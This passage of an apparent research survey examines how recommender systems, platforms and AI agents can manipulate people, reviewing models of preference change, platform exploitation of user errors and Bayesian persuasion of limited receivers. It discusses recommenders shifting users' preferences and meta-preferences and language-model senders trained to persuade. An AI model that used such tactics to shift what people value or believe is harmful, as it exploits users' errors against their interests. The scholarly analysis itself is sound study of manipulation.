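The argument depends on our intuitions about Diana, which are less secure than those about Bob because nudging her could be paternalistic. The researchers assume only for the sake of argument that nudging her is right, and elsewhere they call leaving her alone roughly acceptable and nudging her hard to assess. If leaving her alone is fine, inaction is right in both stories and the conflict disappears. The argument would be stronger with a case where inaction is clearly bad, such as a patient whose depression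 makes them refuse treatment they would later be grateful for.

Another objection is that the stories differ in ways a better model would include. Bob, for instance, comes to hold false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from real people and turn it into rewards. This difficulty is practical, so other models could still add some of the missing information.

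### Preferences about preferences

One candidate is a person's meta-preferences, which *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) defines as preferences about other preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. A person can also want a different preference in future, such as someone who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *preference-change preferences* for preferences about the process by which one's preferences change.

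Ashton and Franklin criticise proposals that remove a recommender's incentive to change users or penalise it for changing them. Some users welcome such changes, and Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't identify which users do. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also let users see and reject what it has inferred about their tastes.

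This would distinguish Diana's story from Bob's if Diana wishes she felt like exercising and Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because each reward function scores actions and states but not changes from one cognitive state to another. They suggest scoring these changes too.

But a system can influence meta-preferences too. Suppose the recommender may show Bob conspiracy theories only with his consent, and he initially refuses. It could first use one step to show him videos that praise people who listen to every side. Bob scores these at 0 instead of 10, but he then consents. The total is the same as before with one fewer step, or 100H − 300. With the consent rule, influence increases the total only if there are at least four steps, instead of three.

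Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a person's meta-preferences and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. More recent evidence gives some reason to think that deeper commitments can be changed too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted people's moral values in a chosen direction and that the shifts persisted. Moral values aren't the same as meta-preferences, but people often rely on them to decide which of their desires to endorse.

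Requiring consent for changes to meta-preferences as well raises the same problem one level up. Using the person's initial meta-preferences brings back lock-in, and judging by their later view brings back the weakness of final reward. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, has the same difficulty in its classification rules. It classifies a new value as legitimate if it fits the user's deeper commitments, and as distorted if the user later regrets it and attributes the regret to the AI. The regret test would miss the change in Bob if he were fully converted, because he would not regret it.

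Kanwal and Tran instead combine several safeguards. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between someone's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much they would object, at the end, to what happened.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast their preferences move away from a baseline.
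- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences don't grow, on average.
- *Empowerment* preserves their options when the system is unsure what they want.

Reflective endorsement alone would let the recommender convert Bob to conspiracy theories. Bounded influence might stop it, but if both cases use inaction as the baseline, any limit strict enough to protect Bob would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise. Epistemic integrity separates the cases because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while exercise doesn't make Diana's less accurate. It tracks beliefs separately from preferences, so the two cases are no longer mathematically identical. It can't help when a system changes what people value without telling them anything false.

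Kanwal and Tran sketch the framework without an algorithm or experiment. They do not specify the baseline, the limits or how to measure each quantity, and say these choices involve value judgements. They also concede that comparison with the no-intervention case is a poor guide when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction.

Tan and colleagues doubt that any aggregation of one person's preferences will be enough. They think a system can reasonably aim at what someone would want if better informed. This aim covers people who change their minds because they learn something, but not people whose values drift, who deliberately take up a new way of life, or who adapt to oppressive conditions, because their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. For these cases, they propose judging the system by a standard for its role, which is that of a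 good assistant.

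## Economic models of platforms that profit from users' mistakes

If influence can change what people want, it is hard to say what their interests are. Most economic models of platforms avoid this problem by fixing the user's interests in advance and assuming that the user makes a particular mistake in pursuing them. The modeller can then work out how much the platform earns from the mistake and how much the mistake harms the user.

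### Products that hide their faults

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that sells products to a user who can't tell at first which ones are good. At each moment, the platform offers one of its products at a price. A product's quality θ is fixed at either 1 (high) or 0 (low). The user starts with an estimate μ of the probability that a product is high-quality and revises it while using the product.

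Only low-quality products produce bad news, so bad news proves that a product is low quality. It arrives at a rate γ, but a fraction λ of low-quality products start out "glossy", meaning that some feature, such as attractive packaging or delayed costs, hides the bad news. Glossiness wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. In mobile games, for example, polished graphics and easy early wins attract players before the costs become clear.

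Acemoglu and colleagues compare a platform before AI, when it knows no more than the user, with the same platform after AI, when it has enough data on similar users to identify which products are initially glossy for this user. Only low-quality products are glossy in the model, so the platform also knows that these products are bad. The user knows that some products are glossy and reasons correctly from experience. Their only mistake is that they don't realise what the platform knows, so they infer nothing from the products it offers or the prices it charges.

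The platform charges the most that the user will pay, which is the user's current estimate of μ. The user's payoff is θ minus this price. Before AI, the estimates are right on average, so the user breaks even. After AI, the platform can use its knowledge to choose what the user tries, which has two opposing effects:

- The *manipulation effect* favours glossy products. Without bad news, the user's estimate rises, and so does the price.
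- The *helpfulness effect* favours other products, because the user will eventually discover that a glossy product is bad and stop paying for it.

The paper shows that if glossiness wears off fast enough, the helpfulness effect dominates, and the platform's extra information increases its profit, the user's payoff and their sum. If glossiness lasts long enough, the extra information still increases profit but reduces the user's payoff and the sum. In this second case, adding products increases profit further and makes the user worse off if there are already enough products and the user's initial estimates of them are similar. The first two results apply above one threshold for ρ and below another, so they don't cover values in between.

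The article grew out of a working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), which has the same model and the same three results. A 2024 manuscript of the article combines the two effects into one theorem and adds that the results hold even if low-quality products are only more likely to be glossy. The policy suggestions changed more. In 2023, Acemoglu and colleagues considered limiting the size of platforms but worried this was too blunt. The 2024 manuscript instead lists restrictions on data collection, transparency about how platforms use data, and support for new competitors.

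### How long glossiness has to last

The working paper gives formulas for the probability that each kind of product has had no bad news, and the *Online Appendix for "When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation"* repeats them. Suppose the user initially believes every product has a 0.5 chance of being good, half of the bad products are glossy, and γ is 1. The table shows what happens at time 2 if the platform has offered the same product since the start. Revenue and payoff are averages that count a product as earning nothing once bad news has arrived.

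| How fast glossiness wears off | Product | Chance of no bad news yet | Price if no bad news | Platform's revenue | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (ρ = 0.1) | Glossy | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Slowly (ρ = 0.1) | Not glossy | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Quickly (ρ = 10) | Glossy | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Quickly (ρ = 10) | Not glossy | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

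When glossiness wears off slowly, the platform earns more at time 2 from a product it knows to be worthless (0.59) than from one that is probably good (0.47). The user loses 0.59 on average instead of gaining 0.20. When glossiness wears off quickly, the platform earns far more from the product that isn't glossy, and the user gains slightly. The price is higher than when glossiness wears off slowly because the absence of bad news is better evidence of quality.

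Until about time 5, a glossy product with ρ = 0.1 is less likely than the other product to have produced bad news. The platform's choice therefore also depends on how heavily it discounts later revenue.

The example also shows why a larger catalogue can hurt the user. Each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 76% with five products and over 99% with 20. If glossiness is almost permanent, the platform needs only one glossy product to exploit the user for a long time.

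### Content that is hard to stop watching

Users in the glossiness model have mistaken beliefs but no trouble acting on them. Kleinberg and colleagues instead study users who understand a platform well but can't always stop using it.

In their model, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self share control. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides. An item is worth v̄ on average to the forward-looking self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. If the user visits at all, the expected results are:

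Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part the user fails to avoid. Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With p = 0, the user watches 5 items and gets a utility of 5. Raising p to 0.8 lengthens the session to 9 items but cuts utility to 1. At p = 0.83, the session reaches 10 items and utility falls to zero. If p rises any further, the forward-looking self stops visiting, and engagement drops from its peak to zero.

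Better content can produce the same increase in engagement. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.89, the session also grows from 5 items to 9, but utility rises to 9. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two changes apart, so even a well-meaning one may make the harmful change.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If v̄ in the example equals 2 + p, utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, while session length increases throughout.

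The paper proves that when the most engaging content is worse for users than other available content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking this by asking users how long they wanted to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, users would say 5 items, although they watched 9.

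### Advertising that changes what people will pay

In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) assume that someone can pay to increase how much each consumer is willing to spend on a product, and that a monopolist then sets a single price for everyone. They don't specify any psychological mechanism, but they have in mind advertising that persuades without informing, including the influence of recommender systems and language models.

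In their main example, consumers initially value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cost of advertising to a person grows with the square of the increase in their valuation. Without advertising, the monopolist charges 0.5. If it must raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, it charges 4/7 (about 0.57). If it can target individuals, it charges about 0.82 and raises the valuations of people who started between 0.18 and 0.82 to exactly that price. It would waste money by advertising to people who would buy anyway, or by raising someone's valuation without getting them to buy.

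Dai and Koh measure the effect on consumers in two ways. If advertising is manipulation, a purchase should be judged by the buyer's initial valuation. Total consumer surplus (what purchases are worth to consumers minus what they pay) then falls from 0.125 without advertising to about −0.19. If advertising makes the product more enjoyable, the purchase should be judged by the final valuation, and surplus falls to about 0.02. Consumers lose under both standards in this example because even those whose valuations didn't change have to pay the higher price.

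The same power can also help consumers. A designer who wanted to maximise consumer surplus, measured by initial valuations, would advertise to people who initially value the product between about 0.07 and 0.27. The monopolist would then cut its price to about 0.27 to sell to them. Total consumer surplus would roughly double, although the people who saw the advertising would pay more than they initially thought the product was worth. A ban on targeting would limit the harm but also rule out this benefit. Dai and Koh show that a regulator with enough information could do better by choosing who can be targeted and capping how far advertising can raise their valuations.

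### What each model counts as a mistake

| Model | The user's mistake | The user's true interest | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Inferring nothing from what the platform offers | Product quality minus price | The same platform without data on glossiness |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Continuing on impulse | The forward-looking self's utility | Other content that the platform could show |
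| Dai and Koh | Paying more because of advertising, if this is a mistake at all | The initial or final valuation minus price | The same monopolist without advertising |

The glossiness model has the least controversial welfare standard, since a user who knew that a product was bad wouldn't buy it. But this is partly because the modellers assume that quality is objective. Kleinberg and colleagues must also judge that impulsive enjoyment doesn't count towards welfare. Dai and Koh leave the choice of standard open, although behavioural welfare economics offers some criteria for choosing one.

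The comparisons also affect how bad the results can look. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the forward-looking self stays away from the platform if it expects the user to end up worse off by joining, so users expect to lose only relative to a better version of the platform. Users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model can end up worse off than if they had stayed away, because they keep expecting to break even.

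### When users learn to distrust the platform

The harm in the glossiness model depends on users not learning from the platform's offers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users did learn, one possible equilibrium is that they would treat any offer other than their highest-rated product as a sign of manipulation. The platform then couldn't use its extra information, which would protect users when glossiness is long-lived but deprive them of useful recommendations when it is short-lived. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether manipulation would last as people got used to AI. In a summary of their working paper for the Brookings Institution, they also say it is unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate less, and that this may depend on whether consumers recognise the possibility of manipulation.

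Kleinberg and colleagues' result is more robust because the users in their model already know what the platform will do. They can use this knowledge to avoid the platform, but it doesn't help them stop once they have started using it.

Dai and Koh consider people who can avoid the platform altogether, though they don't model people learning to resist advertising. People join if they expect more surplus from the platform than from their alternatives, so a platform that charges sellers for advertising has to leave users some surplus to attract them. This limits the harm only if people can predict how they will fare on average.

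In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), naive consumers can become sophisticated at a cost, and do so if they would lose more by staying naive. Exploiting each naive consumer more therefore leaves fewer of them to exploit. As a simplified example, suppose that the costs of learning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a firm gains only the amount x that each naive consumer loses. A fraction x of consumers learn, so the firm earns x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5, when half of the consumers learn and the firm exploits the other half. The paper assumes that consumers correctly judge what they would gain by learning, which is a strong assumption about people who don't yet understand how they are being exploited.

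Transparency is another possible remedy. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that earns a higher commission on one of two products and steers the consumer's search towards it. It compares a consumer who can observe the platform's algorithm with one who can't. A consumer who knows the algorithm can draw inferences from what it shows, which consumers in the glossiness model don't do.

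Users could also have software judge which platforms to trust. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), an AI agent compares recommendations from several platforms, each of which can exaggerate how relevant its items are. The agent updates its record of each platform's credibility after the user consumes a recommended item. Such an agent would have trouble judging glossy products, because they continue to look good for some time after purchase.

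### Shopping agents with biases of their own

An AI agent that shops for someone can itself be a target of manipulation. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which a platform ranks six sellers' products and an AI agent chooses one for the consumer. The platform learns by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' bids and which products to give badges. Sellers learn how much to bid and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. Affonso measures the consumer's interest as the chosen product's quality minus its price.

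When only the sellers learned, consumer surplus rose by 9.6%. Better sellers had more money to spend on descriptions, and the platform still ranked products by quality. Surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned and by 37.1% when both learned, more than twice the 17.4% fall from adding the two separate effects. The platform's ranking gave prominent positions to high bidders, and the sellers' descriptions made those positions more effective. Neither side communicated with the other or needed to know that the agent was biased.

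The agent is a logit choice formula, not a live language model, and its settings make the harm easy to produce. The top position adds 1.30 to a product's apparent utility, whereas the quality gap between the best and worst products adds only about 0.1. Affonso chose these values to match published measurements, including a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer agents may have weaker biases. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points. With an agent whose choices depended only on quality and price, it was 0.7 points.

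## Information design for people with limited attention or noisy choice

A platform can also influence people through what it tells them. Economists study this as information design, in which a sender chooses what information to provide and a receiver acts on it. The basic model, Bayesian persuasion, assumes a receiver who makes no mistakes, so it shows how much influence is possible without exploiting any weakness.

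### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, and must report the outcome honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. These make up 60% of defendants, and half of them are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the verdicts. The model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60%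 of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation average out to the belief before it. Here, the judge's probability of guilt falls to 0 in 40% of cases and rises to 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages 0.3. Lowering it to 0 does not reduce the prosecutor's chance of a conviction, because the judge would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

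The judge is right in all of the acquittals and half of the convictions. That is 70% of cases, the same as without an investigation. Free information can't lower an ideal Bayesian's expected payoff, because they can always ignore it and choose as before. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be the reason.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this reasoning to lobbyists who fund research. In their example, a lobbyist facing a rational politician commissions either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. Real industry-funded studies, however, often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest several possible explanations: the intended audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or their payoffs may differ from those in the example.

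### A judge who chooses noisily

The guarantee fails if the judge follows the logit rule. For example, suppose the judge gets a utility of 0 from acquitting and 2p − 1 from convicting, where p is the probability of guilt, and the rationality parameter is 5. Only 5% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor has a weak forensic test that clears 75% of defendants completely and leaves the rest with a 0.2 probability of guilt.

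| Situation | Probability of guilt | Chance of conviction | Judge's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.05 | 1.1% | −0.0099 |
| Test clears the defendant (75% of cases) | 0 | 0.7% | −0.0067 |
| Test doesn't clear the defendant (25% of cases) | 0.2 | 4.7% | −0.0285 |
| Average with the test | 0.05 | 1.7% | −0.0121 |

The test is accurate and the judge interprets it correctly, but it leaves the judge worse off. Acquitting is the better choice whatever the result, so the test only changes how often the judge makes a mistake. The extra mistakes after a result that points to guilt outweigh those avoided after one that points to innocence. At this level of noise, any information that keeps the probability of guilt below about 0.26 also leaves the judge worse off.

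The loss is small, and the prosecutor would prefer better evidence. A test that always revealed the truth would raise convictions to 5.6% and the judge's payoff to 0.043, so the prosecutor has a reason to use the harmful test only if nothing much stronger is available.

Noise in the judge's decisions can even protect the judge. In the original case, 30% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor can choose any investigation. The noisy judge would convict only half the time at a 0.5 probability of guilt, so the prosecutor does better with evidence that raises the probability of guilt to about 0.68. The noisy judge then convicts 38% of defendants and is right in 83% of cases, while an ideal judge facing the prosecutor's best strategy convicts 60% and is right in only 70%.

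Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, prove a general version of this result for receivers who choose between two options by the logit rule. They first assume that the sender only cares which option the receiver picks, as an advertiser might. At every level of rationality, the sender's best strategy is then a form of censorship that reveals the least favourable facts exactly and combines the rest into a single message. The sender combines less when the receiver is less rational, so less rational receivers get at least as much information as more rational ones.

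A sender could instead just recommend one option or the other. This works as well as giving more detail when the receiver is ideal, but it can be much worse for the sender when the receiver is noisy. Noisy receivers sometimes pick the option the sender prefers by mistake, and they do so more often when it is only slightly worse for them than the alternative. The sender therefore gains by telling them when the facts are only mildly unfavourable to that option.

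Senders may not know how rational their receivers are. Feng and colleagues show that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, the censorship strategy designed for a fully rational receiver earns at least half of what the sender could earn by knowing the receiver's level of rationality. No such guarantee exists if the payoff does depend on the facts. For example, a platform that earns more from some videos than from others may have much more to gain from learning how error-prone its users are.

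### Receivers who have to pay attention

Models of rational inattention assume that processing information takes effort and that people direct their attention to where it is most useful to them. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leaves the judge no better off than having no report, so if reading the report takes any effort, the judge will ignore it and acquit everyone. Suppose the judge will read the report only if it raises the share of correct verdicts by at least five percentage points. The prosecutor then has to make the report accurate enough to raise that share from 70% to 75%, which lowers convictions from 60% to 55%. The gain in accuracy only offsets the judge's effort, but the judge convicts fewer innocent people.

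*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models receivers who choose how much effort to put into paying attention, which determines their chance of seeing the sender's message. The sender doesn't know how hard receivers find it to pay attention or how good their alternatives are. The sender uses the same kind of censorship strategy whether or not attention takes effort, but reveals more when it takes a little effort than when it takes none.

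Receivers who can investigate for themselves also constrain the sender. In the original example, any extra evidence would help a judge who is exactly undecided. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018) shows that the sender can find a best strategy among those that leave the receiver no reason to gather more information.

Inattention can help the sender when receivers choose which parts of a message to absorb. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, assume that the effort of attention depends on how much information the receiver takes in. A sender who shares the receiver's goals uses simple messages to focus attention and reduce mistakes. A sender with conflicting goals uses detailed messages to exploit inattention and cause mistakes. UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* illustrates the model with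 a shopping website, where shoppers decide how long and in what order to look at a page.

The detailed page can leave rationally inattentive shoppers worse off than a clearer page would, but not worse off, on average, than no page at all, because they can ignore it. This holds only if they correctly judge how much attention to give the page. People who overestimate its usefulness can end up worse off than with no page.

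### Receivers who misjudge evidence

People may also draw the wrong conclusions from what they read. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) study receivers whose beliefs are a systematic distortion of the correct ones. For example, a "conservative Bayesian" moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one the evidence justifies. The sender knows about the distortion and takes it into account.

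Such mistakes can make persuasion harder or easier. The worst receiver for a sender is one who never changes their mind, and the best is one who believes whatever the sender suggests. In the prosecutor example, if the judge starts to convict when the true probability of guilt reaches q, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate of 0.3/q. Compared with having no information, the investigation makes the judge right more often if q is above 0.5 and less often if q is below 0.5.

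The table applies this formula to judges with different limitations. Without an investigation, all of them would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

| Judge | True probability of guilt needed to convict | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Conservative, moving three-quarters of the way | 0.57 | 53% | 77% |
| Makes careless calculations, with errors of up to 0.05 | 0.55 | 55% | 75% |
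| Treats two copies of a report as independent | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| Treats five copies of a report as independent | 0.34 | 89% | 41% |

The conservative judge benefits from needing stronger evidence. The careless judge represents a computational limit. The prosecutor can't predict the careless judge's errors, and in this illustration allows for the worst one by providing slightly stronger evidence than an ideal judge would need. De Clippel and Zhang call this robust persuasion.

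The last two judges suffer from correlation neglect, meaning they count repeated evidence as new. If two witnesses pass on the same laboratory result, these judges update on it twice. Every statement they hear is accurate, but they would be right more often if they heard nothing. With enough repetition, a sender can get close to their best possible outcome.

De Clippel and Zhang describe another computational limit, overload, in which the receiver ignores any investigation with too many possible findings. This doesn't restrict a sender who needs only a few. Against an otherwise ideal receiver, the sender never needs more findings than there are possible states of the world, so the prosecutor needs only two.

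A receiver's bias can also help both sides or hurt the sender alone. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee, Abe, investigates a risky project for a manager, who may assign it to Abe, to Bob or to no one. If the news is too good, the manager picks Bob. Abe therefore hides some of the good news from an ideal manager and expects a payoff of 0.25. A slightly conservative manager reacts less strongly to news, so Abe can reveal more without losing the project, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

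In another example, a firm decides what to tell a consumer about how well a product suits them. An ideal consumer buys too often. A consumer who is biased against the product buys only after better news, so the firm must recommend it more selectively. A moderate bias makes the consumer better off, but a strong enough one prevents any sale.

These examples reflect a general theorem by de Clippel and Zhang. If two different rules for distorting beliefs each keep different correct beliefs distinct, neither rule is at least as good for the sender as the other in every persuasion problem. This holds even if one of the rules is correct Bayesian updating. Rules can be ranked in narrower cases. For instance, a sender who wants the same action whatever the facts never does better with a more conservative receiver.

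Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that senders often gain by giving information in stages to a conservative Bayesian, but never to an ideal Bayesian. A conservative judge who sees proof of innocence still thinks guilt is possible, so the prosecutor can try again. With the conservative judge in the table, a second round aimed at defendants cleared in the first could raise convictions from 53% to about 55%.

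### Simulated trials

These results show what a sender could do if receivers behaved as the models assume. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) describes evidence from outside the laboratory as sparse and proposes a test of whether people's choices are consistent with persuasion by an unseen sender. To use the test, an analyst must know what the receiver wants and how often they make each choice in each state of the world. The test also assumes that the receiver is an ideal Bayesian, so it isn't designed to detect a sender who exploits mistakes.

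Simulations can cover a wider range of receivers. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds persuasion games from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution presents evidence over three rounds, and a language model playing the court decides whether to convict. The prompts give the model an equation for updating its beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, a conservative version of it, or a rule that overweights new evidence.

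The large models followed these instructions fairly well. When the prosecution presented its strongest evidence first, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after one round if told to use Bayes' rule, and in 26% if told to use a rule that pulled its beliefs towards a fixed reference point. Even when the models were told to use Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence affected their verdicts in ways that the rule doesn't allow.

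Small models were worse at following the equations, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them with a reward for matching the correct result. Their average error fell by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. The team also fitted an updating rule to verdicts from 446 court sessions. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better when given the fitted parameters than when asked to play a judge with a described personality.

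Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as senders. Senders trained on several kinds of receiver changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, on average, than senders trained only on Bayesian receivers. They were also better at persuading GPT-5-mini, which they hadn't trained against. Cheng and colleagues cite de Clippel and Zhang's theorem to support using varied receivers. No updating rule is easiest to persuade in every problem, so a sender trained on one rule may do badly against another. But the theorem is about the sender's payoff, not about which rule best describes people.

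The training results are evidence about persuading language models. Matching old verdicts gives the simulations some connection to human decisions, but it doesn't show that the trained senders would persuade people. If they did persuade people, the method that makes a safety test more realistic could also make a manipulative system more effective.

### Manipulating with the truth

The prosecutor in the original example must report every result, but a sender who can withhold results may also be able to persuade without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs experiments privately and then chooses which findings to reveal. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as one who commits to a reporting rule in advance.

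Senders can also offer an interpretation of facts the receiver already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who propose ways of making sense of past data, such as an investment's record. Even when the data are accurate, the interpretation can be false or misleading and lead the receiver to a bad conclusion, so this kind of persuasion goes further than revealing only truths.

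If manipulation means exploiting people's errors in ways that harm them, a sender can manipulate while telling only the truth. The clearest case is the repeated laboratory report, which a rule against false statements wouldn't prevent. It works because the judge counts the same evidence more than once, and it leaves the judge worse off than if the sender had said nothing.

It is harder to say whether the original prosecutor manipulates the judge. The judge understands the investigation, interprets its result correctly and does no worse than with no information. The judge reaches the correct verdict in 70% of cases, compared with 100% under a full investigation. But this loss comes from the prosecutor's control over the evidence and would occur even with a perfectly rational judge.

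A possible test is whether the tactic would still work on an ideal Bayesian who knew how the sender had chosen the information. Repeating a report fails this test, and the original investigation passes it. The weak forensic test is a less clear case. It wouldn't change an ideal judge's verdict, so the extra convictions come entirely from the noisy judge's errors. But someone who wasn't aiming at those errors could cause the same harm, as with the late-night countdown.

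The test also covers only effects on the receiver. Half of the people the ideal judge convicts are innocent, and the judge's payoff doesn't include their losses.

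## Behavioural welfare economics as the standard of a person's interests

The models so far assume that the modeller knows a person's interests. For real people, economists usually infer these interests from choices, so someone who picks tea over coffee is taken to be better off with tea. A theory of manipulation can't rely on this inference, because if every choice showed what was good for the chooser, influencing someone's choices could never harm them. In Dai and Koh's model of advertising, for example, people buy only when their valuation after seeing the advertising is at least as high as the price, so no purchase can be a loss when judged by that valuation.

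Behavioural welfare economics looks for a way to tell which of a person's choices are mistakes. It deals mainly with choices that vary with how the options are presented, rather than with preferences that change over time.

### A criterion that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still judge a person's interests by their choices, but rely only on choices that don't conflict. They separate the options from the circumstances of choosing, which other economists call frames. A frame might include which option is the default or an irrelevant number the person has just seen. Option x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

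Suppose an irrelevant number on the screen can shift the most a viewer will pay for a film anywhere between $5 and $8. Whatever the number, renting the film is good for the viewer at less than $5 and bad at more than $8. Between these prices, the criterion gives no answer. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion approaches that of standard economics as such inconsistencies shrink, and that it never ranks options in a circle. They also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice settles fewer comparisons.

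Now suppose a viewer continues watching when autoplay is on and stops when it is off. The viewer chooses each option over the other in one of the two frames, so the criterion ranks neither as better and does not determine whether autoplay does harm. If an analyst excludes the choice made with autoplay on, stopping is better and autoplay harms the viewer. If the analyst instead excludes the choice made with autoplay off, continuing is better and switching autoplay off harms the viewer.

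This lack of a ranking favours whoever designs the frames. A viewer might stop in 99 layouts and continue in only one, but that one exception is enough to prevent the standard from ranking stopping above continuing. A platform that finds a layout that keeps people watching therefore also produces the choice that makes the layout's effect impossible to criticise by this standard.

Autoplay may be part of the option rather than a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. By this test, the uninterrupted flow between episodes could be part of what the viewer is choosing, while having only ten seconds to find the stop button is a circumstance of choosing. If the viewer values the flow, continuing with autoplay and continuing without it are different options,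 so the viewer's choices with and without autoplay don't conflict.

### Which frames to exclude

A definition of manipulation can't exclude the choice made under autoplay on the grounds that autoplay is manipulative, although Bernheim and Rangel mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". The reasoning would be circular, because autoplay is manipulative only if it works against the viewer's interests, and stopping is in the viewer's interests only if the analyst has already excluded the choice made under autoplay. Someone who thinks that switching autoplay off manipulates people into missing shows they enjoy could use the same reasoning to exclude the choice made without autoplay, and conclude that it is in the viewer's interests to keep watching.

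Asking viewers which setting they prefer doesn't settle what is in their interests. A viewer might switch autoplay off every morning and regret it every evening. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between ways of choosing as just another choice. The viewer makes the morning choice away from the temptation, and the dispute is about whether such choices are a better guide to the viewer's interests than those made in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that they are, since it counts only the forward-looking self.

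Bernheim and Rangel propose using evidence other than choices. They exclude a situation if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because of inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An analyst can establish that the visitors overlooked the traffic without first deciding what is good for them. In less obvious cases, the evidence could be a test of what someone knew, their own account of what they missed, or a brain scan. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when drug-related cues are present, so choices made near those cues are a poor guide to welfare.

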